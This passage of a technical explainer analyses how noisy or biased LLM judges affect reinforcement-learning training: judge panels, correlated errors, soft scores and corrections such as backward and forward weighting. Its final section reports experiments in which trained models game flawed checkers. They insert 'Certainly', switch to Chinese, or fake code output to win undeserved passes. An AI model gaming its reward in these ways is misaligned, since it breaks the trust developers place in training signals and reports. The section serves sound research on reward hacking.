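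Voting helps only if each grader is right more often than wrong. If graders wrongly reject a particular kind of good answer 60% of the time, a majority of three independent graders rejects it 65% of the time. Even when mistakes are independent, each added vote helps less than the one before. In Yagubyan's data, the benefit of rerunning one judge levelled off after about 20 runs.

### The limit set by shared errors

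Everything so far assumes that each grading makes its own mistakes. Suppose instead that the errors in any two gradings of the same output correlate at r. The variance of the average error is then

var(E) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

which never falls below r × var(E), however many grades the developer buys. The table starts from λ = 0.5 and shows the share of the variance in the average score that comes from true quality.

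| Error correlation (r) | 2 grades | 4 grades | 9 grades | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

At r = 0.4, four grades per output raise the share from 0.5 to 0.65, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.71.

Regrading doesn't reveal this limit. With r = 0.4, two gradings correlate at 0.7, from which the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that two averages of four grades each would correlate at 0.90. That prediction is correct, but true quality accounts for only 0.65 of the variance in each average.

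Shared error also removes the small advantage of replicates in the 16-grade budget. At λ = 0.25, grading eight outputs twice gained slightly more than grading 16 once. An error correlation of just 0.07 cancels this advantage, and a correlation of 0.4 lowers the gain with two grades per output from 0.90 to 0.81.

### One judge repeated or several judges

Averaging several runs of one judge reduces the noise between runs but not the effect of the judge's own preferences. Averaging across a panel of judges can reduce both. In the earlier example with several judges, the variances were 0.5 for agreed quality, 0.3 for a judge's own preferences and 0.2 for noise between runs, so agreed quality made up half the variance of one grading. Averaging four runs of one judge raises that share to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.05) = 0.59. With the same number of grades, four judges who each grade the whole group once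 raise it to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.075 + 0.05) = 0.80.

This assumes equally good judges whose preferences are unrelated. Real panels often do worse because their judges share errors. Kohli converts the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r, into a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. Five judges supplied 1.96, and a panel of any size with that correlation could not exceed 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

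The panel's majority vote barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and lost to it on the other three, by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy made almost no difference. But a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best, and using a panel at least avoids the risk of choosing the worst one.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), by contrast, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual member, even though it was worth only 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations of the same model family and at 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family was worth more than adding a new prompt. Retraining the same model also gives a less independent judge than using a different model does. Hossain and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, and the two versions' errors correlated at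 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.24 between different models.

Choosing judges means weighing their independence against their accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small open models to six frontier judges doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of three frontier judges, with only 1.4 effective votes, reached 93.3%.

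If two judges' errors are independent, averaging in the weaker judge with equal weight helps as long as its error variance is less than three times the stronger judge's. If the errors correlate at 0.56, the limit is about 1.6 times. The Spearman–Brown formula ignores differences in error variance between judges, so *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats the formula's prediction for a five-judge panel as an upper bound.

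*OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, likewise found that voting didn't help, although at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases. With only two possible verdicts, at least one judge is right whenever they disagree, so the 99% figure mostly means that the judges were seldom all wrong together.

### Coarse scores and ties

Coarse scores lose information even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose quality is normally distributed and an error-free grader passes every output above the median. The verdicts correlate with quality at 0.80, so GRPO keeps most of its signal. Best-of-n loses much more, because the developer must pick at random among the passing outputs. The gain from eight outputs is 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 with exact scores, and 16 outputs only raise it to 0.80.

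Zhang and colleagues measured ties while training two small Qwen models with GRPO, using eight answers per question. They recorded how many pairs of answers in a group had the same reward, and in how many groups all eight answers did. During training, either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B judged each answer against a checklist. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on two medical and two scientific test sets.

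Rating each checklist item from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false reduced ties in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. The trained model scored higher with ratings in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally good and the comparisons were independent, ratings would do better in at least 10 about 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance. That judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, so any benefit probably came from finer distinctions or more stable scores.

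Asking the judge to mark all the checklist items in one call costs less than using separate calls, but it generally produced more ties. The trained model did better with the single call in only six of 16 comparisons. The table compares some of the largest changes in tie rates with the two test scores for the same subject.

| Trained model, judge and subject | Protocol | Tied pairs | Groups with no signal | Test scores |
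|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | Separate calls | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558, 0.516 |
| | One call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547, 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | Separate calls | 32.5% | 4.7% | 0.371, 0.302 |
| | One call | 57.0% | 25.3% | 0.332, 0.306 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261, 0.321 |
| | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262, 0.323 |

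The last pair shows why tie rate is a poor measure of a protocol. Dropping the explanation doubled the ties and left more than a third of groups without a signal, yet the trained model was just as good. Giving the verdict before the explanation led to the best scores in 12 of 16 settings but didn't consistently reduce ties. Some ties are also correct, because the answers are equally good.

Checklists also cause ties because different sets of passed items can add up to the same total. Yazdani and colleagues estimate the quality that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, given how hard each item is and how well it separates better answers from worse ones. On medical prompts, accounting for difficulty separated 83% of the pairs of answers that had passed the same number of items. A model trained on the quality estimates met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on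 point totals. The estimates can also help choose which items to grade. With half the item gradings, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them. Each condition had only one training run.

### Using the judge's probabilities

A language-model judge computes a probability for every possible score before it outputs one. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only the most likely score as a main source of inconsistent scores.

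An expected score of this kind, or soft score, is the average the developer would get by sampling the final score endlessly, and it takes one call. It can't remove noise from any reasoning that comes first. If the reasoning leads to a 4, the judge will put nearly all its probability on 4, even though the reasoning in another run might have led to a 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected score consistently beat the most likely one, which produced the most ties, but that the two became similar after step-by-step reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning spread the probabilities and often improved the judgments. Where reasoning is necessary, the developer still needs several runs to average out its noise.

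### Soft scores and two judges in training

Liu and colleagues tested soft scores and judge panels as training rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps of GRPO on medical questions, with eight answers per question, and tested it on the English part of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. With soft scores, they weighted each judge by 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the judge's score distribution, so a judge whose probability was split between 2 and 5 counted for less. They also tried dropping answers on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. They gave each dropped answer the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so its advantage was zero.

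| Judges | How their scores were used | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Single judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Single judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Soft scores | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Whole-number scores, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
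| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Soft scores, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging a strong judge with a weaker one gave a result between the two. Soft scores alone did slightly worse than either judge in the pair, and only soft scores combined with dropping clearly beat the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which could have favoured models trained on its scores. However, this combination still came first when a judge from another family regraded the answers.

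The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The HealthBench intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The results also change erratically with the cut-off for disagreement. With soft scores, a cut-off of 30% scored 0.365 on the half of the benchmark used to choose the cut-off, while 25% scored 0.235, lower than the untrained model on the full set. For Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping 2% of answers lowered the score on a 1,000-prompt subset from 0.314 to 0.273, and dropping 5% raised it to 0.330. Noise in the grades alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern, and chance differences between runs are probably part of the cause. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Liu and colleagues did train five times per setting. The combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant.

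The dropping rule may also discard useful answers. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek judge, the rule removed a quarter of all answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Part of the disagreement was therefore probably GPT-4o-mini's greater leniency, which would cancel within a group anyway. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing the ratings would keep a constant difference in leniency from triggering the rule.

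## Correcting scores for known error

A developer who has measured a grader's error can also try to correct for it. The corrections in this section use facts about the grader as a whole, such as its reliability or error rates. They can remove a bias or restore the size of a difference that error has shrunk, but finding out which scores are wrong requires grading again.

### Shrinking scores towards the mean

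The oldest correction for a single score is the shrinking described earlier, which multiplies the score's distance from the group's mean by λ. The psychologist Truman Kelley published this formula in the 1920s. If every output has the same λ, shrinking can't change which output scores highest.

Correcting the scores can change their ranking when some are more reliable than others, perhaps because the judge is more erratic on long answers or because some answers were graded more often. Suppose var(Q) = 1 and the group mean is 0. Answer A scores 1.0 with an error variance of 0.25, so its λ is 0.8. Answer B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 4, so its λ is 0.2. The estimates are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher despite its lower score. Over many such pairs, choosing by raw score gains an average of 0.32 standard deviations of true quality, compared with 0.40 when choosing by the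 estimates and 0.56 when choosing by error-free scores.

The same shrinking can bias the policy gradient. A good answer with Q = 1 gets an average estimate of 0.8 if the judge grades that kind of answer reliably and 0.2 if it doesn't, whereas its raw score averages 1 either way. Training on the estimates would therefore favour good answers that are easy to grade over equally good but harder ones. Raw scores are noisier but don't have this bias.

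Statisticians also use Kelley's idea in regression, under the name regression calibration. They replace each noisy predictor with its expected true value and then fit the line. In the earlier example, an extra point of quality saved 10 minutes, but the line fitted to the scores rose by only 5 minutes per point. With λ = 0.5, the estimates are half as spread out as the scores, so the line fitted to them rises by 10. The margin of error also doubles, so the developer has a better estimate of the effect but no stronger evidence that the effect exists.

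### Adding noise in order to remove it

In a regression with several noisy predictors, or a more complicated model, there may be no simple formula for the correction. Simulation-extrapolation, which statisticians introduced in the 1990s, does not need one. The analyst adds random noise to the scores, refits the model, and repeats this with more noise. The results show how the estimate changes as error grows, and the analyst extends that trend back to zero error.

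In the same example, the slope is 5 minutes per point with the grader's own error, 3.33 with twice the error variance and 2.5 with three times. The correct curve through these points reaches 10 at zero error. A quadratic curve reaches only 7.5 and a straight line 6.1, so the answer depends heavily on the shape the analyst assumes. The analyst also has to know the error variance to know how far to extend the curve to reach zero error.

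Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, applied the method to scores from a language-model judge. They wanted to know which qualities of an answer in a research interview predict its contribution to the study's findings. Their data included 16,940 answers from 343 interviews in 14 research projects. GPT-5.4 rated each answer's contribution and seven of the ten qualities they tested. Clarity did not predict contribution. It may not matter, or the judge may have rated it too noisily for the effect to show.

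The researchers added noise to the judge's ratings according to each rating's agreement with human annotators, and estimated standard errors from 500 bootstrap samples. After this correction, clarity still had no detectable effect (p = 0.72), and relevance to the research question was still by far the strongest predictor. But three weaker predictors lost statistical significance, including spontaneity, which is how far an answer goes beyond what the interviewer asked. When a strong predictor is measured with error, weaker ones that correlate with it can appear to have part of its effect, and correcting for the error may reassign that part to the strong predictor.

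The correction was probably too small. Ivey and colleagues measured agreement on 100 excerpts balanced so that high, middling and low ratings were equally common. Ratings in the full data are likely to vary less, which would make them less reliable. The same judge rated both the predictors and the outcome, and adding independent noise doesn't remove the errors they share.

Simulation-extrapolation corrects an estimated relationship, so it can't improve the score of any one output. But a developer could use it to estimate how much a better grader would improve the trained model. For example, a straight line through the GSM8K results of the uncorrected runs in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, at J = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, predicts that error-free grading would give 74.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and 66.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. The measured values were 74.3% and 65.7%. For the three larger models, which had only two noisy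 runs each, the same method missed by 2 to 5 points.

### Undoing the errors in pass/fail verdicts

For pass/fail graders, the expected score is FPR + J × truth. Solving for the truth gives the backward correction:

**corrected score = (S − FPR) / J**

Researchers first used this approach to train classifiers on mislabelled data. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7, so a pass becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A good output passes 80% of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, which is its true score. A bad output passes 10% of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which is also its true score.

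The corrected score is also noisier, because dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J². That factor is about 2 at J = 0.7, 11 at J = 0.3 and 100 at J = 0.1. At J = 0.1 with an FPR of 0.4, a pass counts as +6 and a fail as −4. The signal and the standard deviation of the noise both grow by a factor of 1/J, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If a developer needed a hundred times as many outputs to match the precision of an error-free update before the correction, they still need that many after it.

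In Dr.GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies the advantages by 1/J. The FPR is the same for every output, so subtracting the mean cancels it.

### Why normalisation cancels the correction

In GRPO, the correction has no effect because normalizing the scores within each group cancels it. For example, a group with verdicts 1, 0, 0 and 1 has advantages +1, −1, −1 and +1. The corrected scores are 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and 1.29, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before.

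Subtracting FPR shifts all the scores and their mean equally, and dividing by J scales the scores and their standard deviation equally, so normalisation cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues note that the only remaining effect comes from the tiny floor on the standard deviation. Any rule that replaces a pass/fail grader's two scores with two other numbers gives the same normalised advantages, as long as a pass still gets the higher number.

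*Noise-corrected GRPO* avoids the cancellation by changing what GRPO divides by. In place of the standard deviation of the verdicts, it estimates what the standard deviation would have been with an error-free grader. It takes the variance of the corrected scores and subtracts the part that comes from mistakes:

Z = var(corrected scores) − [g × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − g) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

The average corrected score estimates g, the share of good outputs. In a large group, dividing by √Z makes the expected update match the one from an error-free grader.

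Cai and colleagues instead stop using the group's standard deviation. Besides the backward correction, they propose forward weights, which replace the advantage and require only the false-negative rate (FNR). A pass gets a weight of FNR and a fail gets FNR − 1, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the running example. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for good outputs and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J, for bad ones. Training on these weights makes bad outputs less likely relative to good ones, so the expected update points the same way as an error-free one.

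Each weight is the verdict minus the pass rate of good outputs, 1 − FNR. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update of the plain policy gradient. The forward weights therefore leave the factor J in place, and an inaccurate FNR doesn't bias the direction of that update. The weights do change how individual groups affect training, as the table shows for five outputs graded with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. Each cell gives the numbers that multiply the updates for a passing and a failing output.

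| Method | Two of five pass | Four of five pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with or without backward correction | +1.22, −0.82 | +0.50, −2.00 | 0 |
| Dr.GRPO | +0.60, −0.40 | +0.20, −0.80 | 0 |
| Dr.GRPO, backward correction | +0.86, −0.57 | +0.29, −1.14 | 0 |
| GRPO, backward correction, divided by √Z | +1.41, −0.94 | +1.00, −4.00 | 0 |
| Forward weights | +0.20, −0.80 | +0.20, −0.80 | −0.80 |

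The −4.00 shows the weakness of √Z in small groups. If all five outputs were good, we would expect this grader to pass four and fail one by mistake. Yet the correction doubles the penalty for the single fail from −2 to −4.

With noisier graders, Z can be unusable. At an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4, the estimate is zero when one of five outputs passes and negative when four do. On a prompt where half the outputs are good, these two cases make up nearly a third of groups. The algorithm then replaces the estimate with a small positive constant, so the size of the update depends on that constant.

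### Estimating the error rates

Outside an experiment, the developer has to estimate the error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* does this before training, on a calibration set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. For the estimate of J to be within a fraction δ of its true value with probability 1 − η, the paper proves that it is enough to have

number of each kind ≥ 2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

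Estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 answers of each kind when J = 0.7 and 9,700 when J = 0.3. The paper used 747 of each for GSM8K, which guarantees an estimate only to within 0.108 of J. That margin is 18% of J for AceMath-7B-RM and 24% for the other mathematics grader.

The guarantee is very cautious because it has to hold for any error rates. The usual standard-error formula gives about ±0.04 for both graders with 747 answers of each kind. A larger calibration set wouldn't solve the bigger problem that altered answers may not resemble the model's own mistakes.

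Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training, so the estimate can change as the model does. TinyV, a small language model trained to check answers, rechecks a random 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the rule-based checker passes 400 answers and rejects 600. TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and finds 10 correct, which implies that about 100 were wrongly rejected in all. If all 400 passed answers are correct, there are about 500 correct answers, and the FNR is about 100/500 = 0.2. Each update gives the new estimate 10% of the weight and earlier estimates 90%.

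It was reasonable to assume that every answer this checker passed was correct. On 500 mathematics answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. A language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

TinyV's own mistakes matter more. If it also accepted 5 of the 50 rechecked answers that really were wrong, the estimated FNR would rise from 0.20 to 0.27. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study introducing TinyV doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

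With Dr.GRPO, a bad estimate of J does very little harm in theory. It scales the corrected update by the ratio of the true J to the estimated one, so estimating 0.5 when J is really 0.7 makes every update 40% too large but doesn't change its direction. Only the sum of the two error rates matters, so overestimating one can offset underestimating the other.

Cai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with true rates of 0.1 and 0.2, giving the algorithms estimates that were up to 0.1 too high or too low. The backward correction worked well when the estimates were too low and less well when they were too high. The errors hardly affected the forward weights, as expected, because the estimate only changes a constant in that method. A developer who is unsure of the rates should therefore choose lower estimates.

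### Results with the backward correction

*Noise-corrected GRPO* tested the backward correction, using the true error rates, on the training runs with artificially flipped verdicts described earlier. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after training with Dr.GRPO and the gain over the uncorrected run. With error-free grading, the Qwen model reached 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%.

| J | Multiplier (1/J) | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Gain in points | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected | Gain in points |
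|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 71.8% | 0.7 | 70.6% | 10.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 71.2% | 1.8 | 71.0% | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 70.6% | 4.7 | 68.5% | 15.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 68.3% | 6.1 | 54.7% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 56.3% | 8.0 | 38.5% | 3.6 |

At J = 0.1, models trained on corrected scores were still 18 and 27 points below those trained on error-free scores, which fits the fact that the correction doesn't make the updates more precise. On the harder MATH problems, the correction gained two Qwen models 3.6 to 6.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B, which had lost little to grading error, about half a point.

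The paper then replaced the flipped verdicts with real reward models and estimated their error rates. These runs also used Dr.GRPO. APPS is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Reward model | Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 64.0% | 68.5% |
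| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The corrected run did better in all 22 of these Dr.GRPO comparisons, counting the flipped verdicts and the real reward models together. That would be very unlikely if the correction did nothing.

The size of any single gain is much less certain, because each setting had one run. The GRPO experiments give an accidental measure of how much results vary. They include runs with the backward correction followed by ordinary normalisation, which should be the same as no correction. The results should therefore match, but they don't:

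| Grader, with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K | No correction | Backward correction, cancelled by normalisation | Backward correction, divided by √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped verdicts (FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1) | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

By the paper's algebra, the first two columns describe the same training procedure, so the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% must be due to chance or to some unreported difference. The paper instead takes the middle column as evidence that the correction needs √Z to work. The gains from √Z over no correction are 2.2 to 2.8 points, smaller than the 3.7-point drop between the first two columns.

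### Results with the forward weights

Cai and colleagues first flipped verdicts at known rates (an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2). They trained models with eight outputs per problem on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems, and tested them on six math benchmarks. Both corrections brought the models' scores close to those from error-free training.

Uncorrected training also damaged abilities unrelated to the task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% without correction but stayed at about 74% with either correction. The 30-point drop is surprisingly large for a J of 0.7. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, the uncorrected coding model at the same J finished only 2.2 points below the error-free one.

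The next test used a real rule-based checker without added errors. The table shows the average first-attempt success rate on the six benchmarks. "Rechecked" means TinyV reviewed a sample of the rejected answers, and those it accepted counted as passes.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rechecked | Rechecked, with forward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
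| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward weights beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The advantage was less consistent with eight attempts per problem. Two models improved by 1.3 and 2.9 points, and the other two got worse by 0.2 and 0.9. Checking took only 8,255 TinyV calls for the whole Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run.

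In a third test, the FNR was 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for riskier ones, such as decimals, while the FPR was 0.2 for both. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 20.3%. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward weights raised it to 31.9%.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the corrections are robust even when error rates vary. But a formula that treats all passes alike and all fails alike can't know which formats the grader is unfair to. Something else must account for at least part of a 14-point difference. (Gupta and Joshi report that the forward weights failed on another kind of persistent error, wrong reference answers.)

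### Why rescaling might help at all

The gains are puzzling because the corrections add no information about any output. In Dr.GRPO, every corrected advantage is a multiple of the uncorrected one, so the update stays just as noisy relative to its size. Rescaling could still matter in three ways.

One is the balance between the reward and the penalty for departing from the starting model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, write the best possible model under such a penalty as

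π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying all rewards by 1/J has the same effect as multiplying β by J. At J = 0.7, a developer could get the effect of the backward correction by lowering β from 0.01 to 0.007, without changing a single score.

But the penalties in these experiments were too light for this to explain much, as the earlier calculations for the β of 0.01 in *Noise-corrected GRPO* showed. Cai and colleagues used a β of 0.001, which has even less effect. The calculations assume that a network can adjust to each prompt separately, which real networks can't do, but a slightly weaker penalty still seems unlikely to account for 11 points.

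If the penalty hardly matters, multiplying the advantages by 1/J should act like raising the learning rate. In the equation by Rad and colleagues, the learning rate and J appear only as a product, so a higher learning rate makes up for a lower J. That would help in a short run.

The optimiser complicates this explanation. Both sets of experiments used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Adam as naturally scale-invariant for this reason. If every gradient becomes 43% larger, so does the divisor, and the step stays about the same size. Cai and colleagues show that their corrections change the length of the gradient during training, but with AdamW we can infer little from this alone about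 how much the model's parameters change.

A corrected Dr.GRPO run should therefore be almost the same as an uncorrected run with a slightly weaker penalty, yet the corrected run did better in all 22 comparisons. One remaining possible explanation is that *Noise-corrected GRPO* capped the length of each gradient. Larger advantages push more batches up to the cap, which gives the batches more equal influence and could limit the damage from unusually noisy ones.

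Another result suggests that the benefit comes more from how the model is updated than from repairing the grader's errors. At J = 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction beat the model trained on error-free verdicts by 3 to 5 points. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularisation. Flipped verdicts contain less information than correct ones, so the error-free run may have been poorly tuned and might have gained from the same multiplier.

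The gain also depended on clipping. In the 50-step test described earlier, the correction raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.7 points with ordinary clipping. With very tight clipping, it raised accuracy by about 1 point at J = 0.7 and 0.5, and lowered it by 1.2 points at J = 0.3.

The third way is to change how much each prompt counts. Matrenok and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a suitable factor for each prompt turns ordinary training into training for at least one success in k attempts. With k = 4, the factor is 2.9 for a prompt on which the trained model will succeed 10% of the time and 0.004 for one on which it will succeed 90% of the time. This changes which prompts the model learns most from, without making any grade more accurate.

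This can't explain the Dr.GRPO gains, because those runs used the same J for every prompt, but it may explain part of the gains from √Z. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing by a prompt's standard deviation in effect gives each prompt its own step size. √Z changes those step sizes. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, it multiplies the expected update by 1.4 on prompts where half the outputs are good, by 2.2 where 5% are, and by 2.8 where 95% are. The weight therefore increases most on the hardest and easiest prompts, where most of the less common verdicts (passes on hard prompts, fails on easy ones) are wrong.

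Omitting the division by the group's standard deviation is also the most likely explanation for the results of Cai and colleagues. Their uncorrected runs include this division and their corrected runs don't, so the comparison changes both the correction and the division. The backward correction and the forward weights work quite differently, and the forward weights even lower the probability of every output in a group where all of them fail. Yet the two methods, which both omit the division, scored within a point of each other in the format test.

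The rechecking results support the same conclusion. Rechecking alone gives the model new information about individual outputs, but it lowered the average score for three of the four models, perhaps partly because of TinyV's false positives. Adding the forward weights, which contain no such information, raised the average score for all four.

None of these tests includes the run that would settle the question, which keeps the faulty verdicts, drops the division and tunes the learning rate and the penalty. That run needs no calibration set or estimate of J, so a developer should try it first, with several random seeds, and adopt a correction only if the correction does better.

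## Errors that repeat or depend on the output

Random error makes training slower and less precise, but only persistent error favours particular kinds of output. If a judge gives half a point too much to every answer that opens confidently, the model can learn to open confidently, and grading each answer ten times doesn't remove the extra half-point.

In the policy gradient, persistent error B adds a third part to the update, B × ∇ log π. Unlike the part from random error, it doesn't average to zero. It pushes the model towards whatever the grader overrates, and a larger sample makes that push more precise. In the earlier example, detecting the 0.2-point benefit of checking the units took about 400 answers with the habit and 400 without. Under the same conditions, an undeserved half-point for a confident opening takes only 64 of each to detect, so training can reinforce confident openings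 well before it reinforces checking the units.

The same thing happens in best-of-n. Suppose the variances within a prompt are 0.5 for quality (Q), 0.4 for persistent error (B) and 0.1 for random error (E), as for the earlier grader. The highest-scoring of eight outputs then scores 1.42 points above the average, of which 0.71 is quality, 0.57 is persistent error and 0.14 is random error. Regrading that output removes only the 0.14. If the model learns to imitate such outputs perfectly, its average score rises by 1.28 points, nearly half of which is persistent error.

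### Repeated mistakes in a controlled test

How much damage a repeated mistake does depends on whether the model can find it and what the model has to do to exploit it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by building mistakes into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

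| Checker's mistake | What the model learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Nothing specific | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | Avoid the format | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Fails correct answers in English | Answer in Chinese (Qwen) or confuse the language detector with repeated words (OLMo) | A longer delay |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right one | Give approximate answers | Stalls below the error-free run |
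| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Add the word to mostly sound working | Stalls below the error-free run |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Write code and invent its output | Collapses to near zero |

Repeated false negatives did little lasting harm because the model could avoid them and still needed a correct sum to pass, whereas repeated false positives let it pass without one.

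Error rates measured before training don't predict how much the model will learn to exploit the checker's errors. Suppose 2% of a model's wrong answers contain a keyword that guarantees a pass, and the checker makes no other mistakes. J starts at 0.98. Once the model puts the keyword in every answer, every answer passes, so J falls to 0 and the scores contain no signal. The claim that bad outputs die out whenever J is positive assumes that J stays constant, but here training changes it.

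Egashira and colleagues use the conditional advantage to explain why one keyword makes training plateau and another makes it collapse. This is the average advantage that outputs with the keyword would get from an error-free grader. If half the outputs in a large group are right, right answers get +1 and wrong ones −1. A phrase whose answers are right 80% of the time then has a conditional advantage of +0.6, and one whose answers are right 20% of the time has −0.6. In tests with many three-token phrases, common phrases with negative values led to collapse, while common phrases with positive values mostly led to a plateau. Rare phrases with negative values tended to disappear from the outputs before they could damage training.

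A checker's error rate is not enough to certify it. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made strictly fewer mistakes than when it accepted them on both sides, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors teach the model to give answers that are too high or too low.

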